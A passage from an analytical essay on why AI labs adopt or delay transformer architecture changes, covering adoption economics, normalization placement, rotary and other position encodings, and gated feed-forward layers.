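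Hooker warned that specialized chips could make unusual designs even harder to develop. Her example was capsule networks, an image-recognition design that groups features and decides where to send each group. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimized for matrix multiplication. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and was worth building only if its intended use lasted more than three years. Chipmakers therefore tend to build for designs that are already popular, which makes those designs even cheaper. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage over several steps.

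In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) worried that the spread of transformers to images, speech and other fields also makes research path dependent and reduces the variety of methods. One of their comparisons, however, suggests that hardware explains only part of this loss of variety. Spiking networks, whose artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, are difficult to run on standard chips, and few researchers use them. But biological neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs together, and hardly anyone has copied this feature either, although doing so often takes changing only one line of code. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute this to researchers caring about results and having little interest in imitating the brain.

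Hardware alone doesn't explain why transformers won. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grew with the amount of computation, a comparison that doesn't depend on how fast a chip runs each design. Hooker acknowledged that nobody can easily test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different chips. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) encourages researchers to write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which can create a market for it. The hardware lottery therefore predicts long delays for designs that suit current chips badly, especially if no large company will pay for better support.

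### The value of waiting

A laboratory may also delay because it expects to know more later. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered investments that are uncertain, hard to reverse and possible to postpone. Their example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected value of $600:

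−1,600 + (200 + 200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + …) = 600

But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773:

0.5 × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/1.1 + 300/1.1² + …) = 773

It is therefore better to wait, even though building now would be profitable. Farrell and Klemperer also discuss the value of waiting, as part of inertia in adoption, in their survey of switching costs and network effects.

The theory predicts that laboratories will postpone changes whose main risks appear only in full-size models, particularly if a rival may soon publish evidence about those risks. It also predicts that they will adopt cheap, reversible changes much sooner. Waiting differs from lock-in because it ends when good evidence arrives, though outsiders may confuse the two.

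### A simple adoption rule

A rough rule can combine several of these ideas. It is an illustration, and no laboratory is known to use it. Adopt a change if

C(1 − 1/m) > K + pL

C is the planned spending on compute and m is the compute multiplier, so the left-hand side is the money saved by reaching the same quality with less compute. K is the switching cost, p is the added chance that the change ruins the training run, and L is the cost of such a failure.

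Suppose C is $500 million, K is $5 million, p is 1% and L is $300 million. The right-hand side is then $5 million + $3 million = $8 million.

| Compute multiplier | Compute saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | $14.6 million | Gain of $6.6 million |
| 1.016 | $7.9 million | About zero |
| 1.01 | $5.0 million | Loss of $3.0 million |

A large laboratory can thus profit from a 3% improvement, provided it can measure a gain that small. If the chance of failure were slightly above 3% instead of 1%, the gain would disappear. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute budget and a tenth of the potential loss, but the same switching cost, would need an improvement of about 12%. This is consistent with Griliches's prediction that the same percentage gain is worth more to a larger producer.

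The rule leaves out the cost of serving the finished model to users. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on serving, and a new attention layer cuts that by 2%, saving $20 million. Even if the layer had a multiplier of 0.99 and so wasted $5 million of training compute, it would be worth about $7 million after the other costs. This helps explain why companies adopt changes that don't improve quality in a controlled test.

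The calculation also leaves out the value of waiting. If m is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.99, the expected gain from adopting immediately is $1.4 million. If the laboratory could learn m before deciding, it would adopt only if m were 1.05, and its expected gain would be $7.9 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $6.5 million for a test that reveals m.

Once a rival has published working code and successfully trained a large model, an imitator's K might fall to $1 million and its p to 0.2%. A multiplier of 1.01 would then produce a gain of $3.4 million instead of a loss. Many changes may therefore spread quickly after one large success, although each laboratory would prefer someone else to go first.

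The first adopter bears the risk, and its rivals learn from its experience without paying. The rule includes only one laboratory's savings, so it leaves out benefits to competitors and the public, including much of the benefit of a safety-motivated architecture.

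## Normalization: where it sits and why it moved

Most changes to normalization since 2017 take only a few lines of code and were meant to make training runs less likely to fail.

### Two formulas

The original transformer used LayerNorm. It takes a vector v of d numbers, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(v) = γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

The model learns γ and β, which let it stretch and shift the result. RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

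RMSNorm(v) = γ × v / RMS(v), where RMS(v) = √((v_1² + … + v_d²) / d)

For v = (1, 3, 5, 7), with γ = 1 and β = 0, LayerNorm gives (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) and RMSNorm gives (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Doubling every number in v changes neither result, while adding 10 to every number changes only the RMSNorm result.

### Why normalization moved before the layer

The original transformer normalizes after each addition to the residual stream, an arrangement called post-norm:

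x ← Norm(x + F(x))

Here F is an attention or feed-forward layer. Pre-norm instead normalizes only the copy of the stream that the layer reads, and adds one last normalization after the final block:

x ← x + F(Norm(x))

Post-norm models usually need a warm-up, during which the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rises steadily from near zero to its maximum. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, tested how much this matters on a small German-to-English translation model. The model scored around 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with a warm-up of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. A warm-up of 500 steps gave 31.16 at one maximum learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

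The gradient for a weight measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, and training computes these gradients backward from the output. A normalization step that divides a large vector by its size also divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly that size.

In a post-norm model, every normalization resets the stream to a standard size. The vector entering the last one is therefore about as large in a deep model as in a shallow one, and the last layer's gradient stays large. In a pre-norm model nothing resets the stream, so its squared length grows in proportion to the number of layers. The final normalization divides by this greater length and shrinks the gradients. For a model with L layers, Xiong and colleagues proved these upper limits on the last layer's gradient at the start of training, up to a constant factor:

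Post-norm: d √(ln d)
Pre-norm: d √(ln d / L)

Quadrupling the number of layers halves the limit on the gradient in pre-norm models and leaves the post-norm limit unchanged. The proof assumes a simplified model with one attention head, but measurements agreed with the result. The gradient stayed around 1.6 in post-norm models with 6 to 14 layers in each half, but fell with depth in pre-norm models. Post-norm gradients also increased toward the output, so a large step early in training could disrupt the last layers. Warm-up keeps the steps small until those gradients have shrunk.

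Pre-norm also leaves an untouched path through the model. Written out, the stream before the final normalization is

x_0 + F_1(Norm(x_0)) + F_2(Norm(x_1)) + …

In a pre-norm model, a training signal can follow the additions straight back to the embedding x_0, whereas in a post-norm model with 96 blocks it would have to pass through 192 normalizations.

Without any warm-up, the pre-norm translation model also scored around 34. It did nearly as well after 9 passes through the data as the post-norm model did after 15. A pre-norm version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, needed about 500,000 updates to reach a loss that the post-norm version reached after about 700,000. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the paper's claim of a 40% speed-up fits only the order given here.) The pre-norm run used a maximum learning rate three times as high as the post-norm run, which diverged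 at the higher rate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, disputed part of this account. They combined post-norm and pre-norm halves so that gradients no longer faded on their way back through the model, and training still failed. Common optimizers also adjust the step for each weight, which largely evens out differences between gradients. Liu and colleagues instead blamed amplification. Let s_i be the share of the stream's variance that layer i has just contributed. A small random change to all the weights then changes the output of an N-layer model in proportion to

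s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N

In a post-norm model, s_i is roughly constant, so the sum grows in proportion to N. In a pre-norm model, s_i starts at about 1/i, so the sum grows like the logarithm of N. Going from 12 to 96 layers therefore multiplies the disturbance by 8 with post-norm and by about 1.7 with pre-norm. This prediction fitted almost perfectly for random changes but less well for real training updates. Both explanations predict that pre-norm is easier to train, though they differ on the cause.

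### What pre-norm costs

The same 1/i share is also the drawback of pre-norm. Every layer adds to a growing stream, so the 10th layer initially supplies about 10% of the variance and the 100th about 1%. Later layers learn to contribute more during training, but Liu and colleagues found that they still contributed less than in post-norm models. Adding a layer that barely changes the stream has little more effect than widening the layer before it.

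Pre-norm seems to reduce quality. Liu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings, and pre-norm trained successfully in all of them. Post-norm diverged in 7 but beat pre-norm in 7 of the other 8.

*NormFormer* (2021) reported a related problem. During pretraining, early layers of pre-norm models received much larger gradients than late ones, although Xiong and colleagues had found the gradients about equal at the start of training. Adding three normalization operations to each block improved perplexity in models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and increased the parameter count by only 0.4%.

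### From GPT-2 to Llama

OpenAI used pre-norm in GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A few earlier systems had used it, but Raschka credits GPT-2 with making it popular. GPT-2 came out a year before Xiong and colleagues published their proof, so the proof can't have persuaded OpenAI to use pre-norm.

GPT-3 kept pre-norm, according to *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Its success was public evidence that pre-norm worked at that scale. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) cites GPT-3 as the inspiration for its use of pre-norm and training stability as the reason. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) found that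 most large models used pre-norm for stability despite its lower performance. One exception was GLM, whose developers found pre-norm unstable above 100 billion parameters.

Llama also used RMSNorm, as DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla had done. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) suspected that LayerNorm works because it fixes a vector's scale, and that subtracting the mean adds little. They reported speed-ups of 7 to 64%, but the large ones were on networks other than transformers. On a transformer, RMSNorm cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 248 to 231 seconds, or about 7%, with the same translation quality. The speed-up also varied with the programming framework, and on one older translation design it was 34% in one framework and 11% in another.

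A 7% saving would be worth about $34 million on a $500 million training run. The actual saving is probably smaller for large models, because the compute needed for matrix multiplication grows with the square of a layer's width, while the compute needed for normalization grows only in proportion to the width.

RMSNorm doesn't appear to make training more stable than LayerNorm. *Spike No More* (2023) found that loss jumped suddenly at similar points with both in a 350-million-parameter model. In *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) isolated the difference in speed by building the subtraction of the mean into the weights of earlier layers, so that RMSNorm produced exactly the same output as LayerNorm. GPT-2, BERT and several other trained models then ran 2 to 12% faster.

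Guo and colleagues also found some evidence that subtracting the mean is useful. A small translation model learned less well with ordinary RMSNorm than with LayerNorm. But when they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model, RMSNorm gave a slightly lower loss, 0.2526 against 0.2553. RMSNorm is reliably faster, and any drop in quality seems small and inconsistent.

### Extra normalization in newer models

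Developers have since tried other positions that keep the untouched path.

| Arrangement | Update | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | x ← Norm(x + F(x)) | Original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | x ← x + F(Norm(x)) | GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama |
| Output only | x ← x + Norm(F(x)) | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Both sides | x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Beam |

Normalizing a layer's output limits how much that layer can add to the stream. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI did this in OLMo 2 and published a comparison in which training became more stable. But the comparison also added QK-Norm, so it is hard to tell how much moving the normalization contributed, as Raschka points out. OLMo 3 kept both changes, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

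QK-Norm normalizes queries and keys inside the attention layer before comparing them. Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so a few very large scores can take nearly all the weight and destabilize training. After RMSNorm, a query or key with 128 numbers has a length of √128, before any learned scaling. The dot product of a query and a key therefore can't exceed 128, and dividing by √128 limits the score to about 11.3.

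Raschka traces QK-Norm to a 2023 paper on image models, but Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 version. In their test at Tencent, QK-Norm had a z-score of 2.51 and normalization on both sides had a z-score of 2.45. Neither result passed the corrected threshold, so the evidence that either change improves quality is suggestive at most.

Developers may adopt QK-Norm mainly as a precaution. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) describes a 100-billion-parameter model for Japanese whose developers added it for this reason. Training was stable, but they couldn't tell whether QK-Norm was the cause, because another run of the same size was too expensive.

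In Raschka's gallery, 23 cards date from October or November 2026. Nine of them mention QK-Norm, in models ranging from Liquid AI's, with 1.73 billion parameters, to Meta's, with 816 billion. Four of the nine also describe normalization on both sides of a layer: Beam, Domyn Edge, and models from Liquid AI and the German company Aleph Alpha. These are minimum counts because many cards don't mention normalization. Developers are still varying the details. Meta's QK-Norm has no learned scale, and Domyn Edge learns one only for keys. A 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model also normalizes its updates to the residual stream.

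### Models without normalization

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, asked whether transformers need normalization at all. They plotted the inputs of trained LayerNorm layers against their outputs and often found an S-shaped curve. About 99% of values fell in its nearly straight middle, and the layer squashed the extreme ones. Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh or DyT, applies such a curve directly:

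DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

The model learns α, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. DyT treats each number separately, so it doesn't need to calculate a mean or root mean square. Zhu and colleagues' preliminary measurements suggested that this sped up training and inference.

"Transformers without Normalization" replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh in Llama-style models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. Average scores on 15 tasks matched those of the RMSNorm models at every size. The loss was 0.01 higher for the two smaller models and equal, to two decimal places, for the two larger ones.

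That is impressive for such a simple function, but it isn't precise enough to show whether DyT matches RMSNorm. If loss again falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), a rise from 1.59 to 1.60 means RMSNorm could match DyT with about 12% less compute. Rounding could hide a gap almost that large in the bigger models. The runs were also short, at about 3% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo 3.

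DyT needs more adjustment in language models than elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues had to choose different starting values for α and add a learned scale after the embedding. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same embedding scale added to make training converge. In that test, DyT reduced the model's most extreme internal values.

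A successor called Derf replaces tanh with another S-shaped function, erf(αx + s), where the model also learns the shift s. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that Derf classified 82.8% of test images correctly, against 82.5% for DyT and 82.3% for LayerNorm, and that it also did better on DNA sequences. Because Derf's training loss was higher than with normalization, the paper attributed the gains to better generalization. Better generalization is less useful for language models that see most of their text only once, and the higher training loss could be a disadvantage.

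*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) found another weakness of Derf in experiments on image models. Greater depth or larger starting weights hurt Derf more than they hurt pre-norm, and some versions benefited from a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up. Derf may therefore bring back some of the problems that pre-norm solved.

No released large language model is known to use DyT or Derf. Neither name appears on the gallery's cards from late April to November 2026, although this is only weak evidence that no model uses them.

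Some researchers want to remove normalization because it makes a model's internal workings harder to trace. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* showed that fine-tuning can remove normalization from every size of GPT-2 after training, and the largest version's loss rose by only 0.03. Removing it after training avoids the risk of training without it, but gives a company a slightly worse model with no commercial benefit.

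### When reliability is worth a worse model

Pre-norm spread although post-norm often produced a better model when training succeeded. Under the adoption rule C(1 − 1/m) > K + pL, choosing pre-norm can still be rational. Suppose pre-norm has a compute multiplier of 0.98, which wastes about $10 million of a $500 million run. If it also lowers the chance of a $300 million failure by 5 percentage points, it saves $15 million on average. Changing the code costs almost nothing, so the laboratory gains nearly $5 million on average.

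Laboratories could also see the advantage in small models before training large ones, since post-norm models failed without warm-up and pre-norm models didn't. Other arrangements are harder to judge from small models. HybridNorm, which puts normalization before attention and after the feed-forward layer, did well at 1.2 billion parameters in the Tencent test but diverged at 3 billion. A laboratory considering DyT is similarly unsure how it will train at full size, and the published results give it no reason to expect better quality.

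Lock-in explains little here. Developers replaced LayerNorm after it had become standard, and they still move and add normalization steps. They can make these changes because none of them requires a new chip or depends on what other laboratories use.

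## Position encoding: how rotary embeddings became standard and then lost ground

Normalization kept changing, but for several years nearly all leading open models encoded word order the same way. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, appeared in 2021 and became the usual choice after Meta used it in Llama in 2023. By late 2026 many developers had removed it from some layers, and a few had dropped it completely. Position encoding is a better test of lock-in than normalization because one method dominated.

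### Positions as added vectors

Without position encoding, and with one token per word, the first attention layer produces the same output for "today" in "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today", because it averages the same values with the same weights.

The original transformer adds a fixed vector to each embedding. For position k and an embedding of d numbers, entries 2t and 2t + 1 of this vector are

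sin(k / 10000^(2t/d)) and cos(k / 10000^(2t/d))

The first entries of the position vector change quickly from token to token, and the last ones change very slowly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead learned a separate vector for each position. GPT-2 has 1,024 of them, so it can't represent position 1,025.

The transformer's designers found that fixed and learned position encodings performed about equally well, and chose the fixed version because they thought it might work on texts longer than those in training. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) found that it hardly did. A model trained on 512 tokens at a time improved when given up to 20 extra tokens, then leveled off, and got worse beyond 50 extra.

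With either kind of vector, a model must also learn that positions 3 and 5 are as far apart as 103 and 105. Google's T5 model avoids this by adding to each attention score a learned number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. This method worked better on longer texts, but training took at least twice as long in Press and colleagues' software. Narang and colleagues had measured a slowdown of only 8.7% with Google's software and chips.

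### Rotating queries and keys

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, started from a requirement. The score for a query at position m and a key at position n should depend only on the contents x and y of the two tokens and on the distance between them:

f_q(x, m) · f_k(y, n) = g(x, y, m − n)

In two dimensions, rotation meets this requirement. RoPE turns the query by an angle mθ and the key by nθ, where θ is a constant. Suppose that both start as (1, 0). After rotation they are

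q = (cos mθ, sin mθ) and k = (cos nθ, sin nθ)

and their product is

q · k = cos mθ cos nθ + sin mθ sin nθ = cos((m − n)θ)

If θ is 30 degrees, tokens at positions 5 and 3 get a score of cos 60°, or 0.5, and so do tokens at positions 105 and 103. For other vectors the score is |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ), where φ is the angle between them before rotation, so it still depends on position only through the distance m − n.

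Real queries and keys are longer, so RoPE divides their d numbers into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed:

θ_i = 10000^(−2(i − 1)/d)

A vector of 128 numbers has 64 pairs, which rotate at different speeds. The fastest pair completes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. A single speed would leave the position ambiguous, because the angle repeats after each full turn.

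Rotary embeddings add no weights to the model and leave the lengths of the query and key vectors unchanged. They also work with existing attention kernels without modification, because the rotation happens before the model compares queries with keys. A method like T5's, by contrast, has to add a number to every score inside the attention calculation.

Su and colleagues also showed that an upper limit on the score tends to fall as distance grows, which they considered an advantage because distant words are usually less related. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* argues that this decline is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. In Google's Gemma 7B, the fastest-rotating pairs produced attention patterns tied to particular positions. The model relied most on the slowest-rotating pairs, which probably carry meaning.

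### ALiBi and training on short texts

Press and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Attention with Linear Biases or ALiBi. It leaves the vectors alone and subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j − s × (i − j)

The slope s is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the steepest head, a token 10 places back loses 5 points from its attention score, which divides its weight by about 150 relative to the current token. In the shallowest head, it loses 0.04 points, lowering its relative weight by 4%.

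ALiBi's main attraction was that it reduced the time and memory needed for training. A small ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens at a time reached a perplexity of 18.40 on 3,072-token texts. A model with fixed position vectors, trained on 3,072 tokens at a time, reached 18.67 and took 1.84 times as long to train. At 1.3 billion parameters, an ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens slightly outperformed a fixed-vector model trained on 2,048 when both read 2,048 tokens, and the ALiBi model trained 11% faster and used 11% less memory.

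These results don't show that ALiBi models make good use of distant text. Press and colleagues cut their test documents into separate pieces, so the first tokens of each piece had little earlier text to help predict them. Longer pieces leave fewer such tokens, and Press and colleagues found that this largely explained ALiBi's advantage. When both 1.3-billion-parameter models were tested on texts of the training length, ALiBi was no better than fixed vectors.

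ALiBi did reach large models. The BigScience collaboration used it in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022, and the company MosaicML used it in its MPT models a year later.

### How much of RoPE's rise was imitation

Su first described RoPE in Chinese blog posts. EleutherAI, a group of researchers that develops open models, brought it to a wider audience in 2021. Its logs on Weights & Biases, a site for tracking experiments, date the first rotary tests to mid-April, days before the *RoFormer* paper came out. EleutherAI compared three methods at two sizes and got these losses:

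| Position method | About 150 million parameters | About 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each position | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5's learned bias | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| RoPE | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The larger RoPE model learned about 30% faster than the one with learned position vectors, and the rotation added only 1 to 3% to the running time. This implies a compute multiplier of roughly 1.27. If that gain held at full size, it would save more than $100 million on a $500 million training run, far more than switching would likely cost.

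EleutherAI's *Position encoding shootout* lists only three runs for the larger comparison, apparently one per method, and each covered only about 8 billion tokens. But RoPE won at both sizes, in two codebases, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured a multiplier of 1.44 in a tiny model. The original paper's evidence was less consistent. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), RoFormer learned faster than BERT in pretraining but clearly beat it on only three of six datasets.

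EleutherAI's tests don't show whether RoPE is better than ALiBi, which appeared four months later. On a small Wikipedia dataset, Press and colleagues found that ALiBi did better than RoPE even when the test texts were no longer than the training texts. Their larger experiment compared ALiBi only with fixed vectors, and the two performed about equally. Fixed and learned vectors also perform about equally, and RoPE clearly beat learned vectors at a similar model size, so RoPE was probably better than ALiBi in larger models. This comparison is indirect because the two teams used different data and software.

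EleutherAI also published RoPE code for four codebases. Its members used one of them to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Press and colleagues credited with popularizing the method. *GPT NeoX 20B*, which describes a larger successor, links to tests that rotated only part of each vector. Google then used RoPE in the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which provided public evidence that the method worked at very large scale.

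Meta's Llama paper named EleutherAI's GPT-Neo as the inspiration for its rotary embeddings and reported no comparison of its own. Many developers then copied Llama's design, including its position encoding. This looks like imitation, although companies may have run tests they didn't publish. Imitation can also be sensible, since adopting a change takes less work and carries less risk after a large model has used it successfully.

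### Stretching a trained model

RoPE's other advantage emerged only after it was popular. EleutherAI noted in 2023 that a RoPE model is limited to the text length used in pretraining, but that researchers had found ways to extend it afterward. Position interpolation, the simplest, divides every position by a factor s:

angle = (m / s) × θ_i

If positions are divided by 4, position 8,000 gets the angles that position 2,000 had in training. The model then needs only brief further training. But neighboring tokens also move closer together, from 1 radian apart to 0.25 in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, which makes their order harder to detect.

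YaRN reduces this problem by leaving the fast pairs unchanged, slowing the slow ones by the full factor s, and blending the two treatments for the pairs in between. It also rescales the attention scores. According to Raschka, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B handles 262,144 tokens without YaRN and 1,000,000 with it.

Developers can also change the constant 10,000 during training. With 128 numbers per key, raising it to 500,000 means the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a full turn, up from about 54,000. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025) lists this flexibility, along with simplicity and effectiveness, among the reasons for RoPE's wide adoption.

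These methods removed much of the reason to choose ALiBi, because developers could now train a RoPE model mostly on short texts and extend it later. ALiBi's penalty also becomes a problem over long distances. If a model uses QK-Norm, which limits each score to between about −11.3 and 11.3, the penalty exceeds that whole range after about 5,800 tokens, even in the head where it grows most slowly. A perfectly matching token 6,000 places back would get less weight than the current token, however irrelevant the current one was.

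### Layers without position encoding

A language model can also do without position encoding, an approach known as NoPE. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, which gives the model some information about order. In "the dog bit the man today", the vector for "man" can include information about "dog", but not the reverse. The first layer's output for "today" is the same as in "the man bit the dog today", but the outputs of deeper layers can differ.

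Experiments in 2023 found that models without position encoding (NoPE) performed better than others on texts longer than those in training, but the models had only about 100 million parameters. Larger developers adopted the idea cautiously. In 2025 Meta, whose earlier models had done much to spread RoPE, left it out of every fourth layer of Llama 4. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did the same in SmolLM3.

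*Rope to Nope and Back Again* proposed using RoPE in local layers, which use sliding windows, and NoPE in global layers, which see the whole text. With a 512-token window, the local layers never handle a distance above 511, however long the text is, so they use only rotations that occurred in training. The global layers use no rotations, so they avoid the problem too. This hybrid did better than a standard RoPE model on both short and long texts, but it also changed how much text most layers could see, so the result supports the combination more strongly than it supports NoPE itself.

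Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, described an early large example, Arcee AI's 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, which uses NoPE in its global layers. By the autumn this was a common design. The 23 cards in Raschka's gallery for October and November 2026 divide as follows:

| Position encoding in the attention layers | Cards |
|---|---|
| RoPE in local layers, none in global layers | 6 |
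| A RoPE variant in three layers out of four, none in the fourth | 1 |
| None | 2 |
| Learned relative bias | 2 |
| RoPE only, sometimes on part of each vector | 5 |
| Not stated | 7 |

The first row includes Beam, Domyn Edge and models from Meta and Aleph Alpha. Mistral's trillion-parameter model uses the RoPE variant. The two models without position encoding, Kimi K3.1 Pro and one from NVIDIA, consist mostly of layers that process tokens in sequence, which preserves their order.

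Of the 16 cards that mention position encoding, 9 describe attention layers without it, but 12 describe RoPE in at least some layers. RoPE's true share is probably higher, because a card is more likely to mention an unusual choice than the standard one. Google's Gemma 4 removes only part of the rotation. Its global layers use p-RoPE, which doesn't rotate the pairs of dimensions that standard RoPE rotates most slowly.

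### Inkling's learned bias

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, departed further from RoPE in July 2026 with Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. Like T5, Inkling adds a learned term to each attention score:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + b_i(i − j)

In T5 the term depends only on distance, while in Inkling it also depends on the content of the current token (LMSYS, 2026). Each attention layer in Inkling produces a fourth set of numbers for every token, alongside the query, key and value, and combines it with information about distance (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026). The model can therefore give more weight to the word immediately before a token in one context and ignore distance in another.

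Raschka found in Inkling's configuration that the position bias covers the full 512-token window in local layers but only the most recent 1,024 tokens in global layers. Global layers can still attend to tokens farther back, but those tokens get no position term. Over long distances, global layers therefore work much like layers with no position encoding (NoPE).

Thinking Machines Lab reported that this bias outperformed RoPE and extended better to longer texts, but it published no figures. Inkling also has short convolutions, which mix information from neighboring tokens and could supply some of the same information about order. Raschka has asked for a controlled ablation of the bias. The gallery lists the bias again in two models from November, Inkling 2 Mini and one with 594 billion parameters, so its use has continued beyond the first release.

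### Was RoPE locked in?

RoPE had several of the features that Arthur associated with lock-in. As it became popular, people wrote better code for it and invented ways to extend it, which made it more attractive to the next developer. This work continues, and in April 2026 *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presented a mathematically equivalent version that runs substantially faster on specialized AI chips. Several of the researchers work at Huawei, which makes such chips.

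Developers began leaving rotary embeddings out of some layers about two years after the first Llama, which could handle only 2,048 tokens. By then they wanted models that could read hundreds of thousands. Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, developers could switch when their needs changed.

The spread of NoPE is only weak evidence against lock-in, because removing a rotation is easy. It needs no new kernel and slightly reduces computation. Inkling is a harder test because its bias changes the attention calculation, which software for running models had to support. Thinking Machines Lab worked with outside teams so that vLLM, LMSYS and others had versions ready on the day of release. Switching took extra work, but a well-funded company could get it done.

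A large early advantage, followed by imitation, therefore explains RoPE's dominance better than lock-in to a worse method does. Imitation may still have ended the contest with ALiBi too early, because once Llama had become the model to copy, few developers had a reason to pay for a full-scale comparison.

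## The feed-forward layer: gated activations and mixtures of experts

Developers have made two big changes to the feed-forward layer since GPT-2, adding a gate and replacing the layer with a mixture of experts. A gate takes a few lines of code, while a mixture of experts needs software that passes tokens between chips and far more memory. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, was first author on an influential paper about each. Google used the gate in a 540-billion-parameter model about two years after the paper on gating, but mixtures of experts took about eight years to become the usual choice for large open models.

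### Adding a gate

The original transformer's feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W₁, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁) W₂, where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

GPT-2 used GELU, a smoother version of the same curve. SwiGLU, now the most common gated layer, adds a third matrix V:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

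The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so each entry of xW controls how much of the matching entry of xV gets through. Suppose an entry of xV is 3. If the matching entry of xW is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the entry of xW is −4, Swish turns it into −0.07 and the product is −0.22.

At the same hidden width, three matrices have 50% more parameters than two. A fair comparison therefore cuts the width to two thirds. With 768 numbers per token and an original width of 3,072, the count is

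Plain: 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592
Gated: 3 × 768 × 2,048 = 4,718,592

The amount of arithmetic in the matrix multiplications is also the same.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used these widths to compare gated and ungated layers in Google's T5 model, which learned to fill gaps in web text. The final losses were:

| Function | Without a gate | As the gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
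| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | Not tested | 1.663 |
| None | Not tested | 1.648 |

Gating lowered the loss by 0.032 to 0.047, while the choice among the three main activation functions changed the gated loss by at most 0.012. Even multiplying xW by xV with no activation function beat every ungated layer, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication.

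Shazeer trained each version only once at full length. But four shorter runs of each had a typical spread of 0.003 to 0.010, and the gap between ReLU and SwiGLU at that stage was 0.053. SwiGLU also raised the average score on the SuperGLUE language tasks from 72.76 to 74.56. The gain on a question-answering test was only 0.24 points, which is within the noise.

Shazeer offered no explanation for these results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood and proposed an explanation based on how gating affects the course of training.

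A laboratory can profit from a gated activation without knowing why it works. At Gundlach and colleagues' efficiency multiplier of 1.17, the change would save about $730,000 even on a $5 million training run, far more than it costs to edit a few lines of code.

### A poorly chosen width

Google used SwiGLU in PaLM in 2022 and kept the hidden width at four times the model width. *LLaMA* names PaLM as the inspiration for its SwiGLU layers but uses two thirds of PaLM's width ratio. The smallest Llama has a model width of 4,096 numbers per token, so its hidden width is about 10,900 instead of 16,384.

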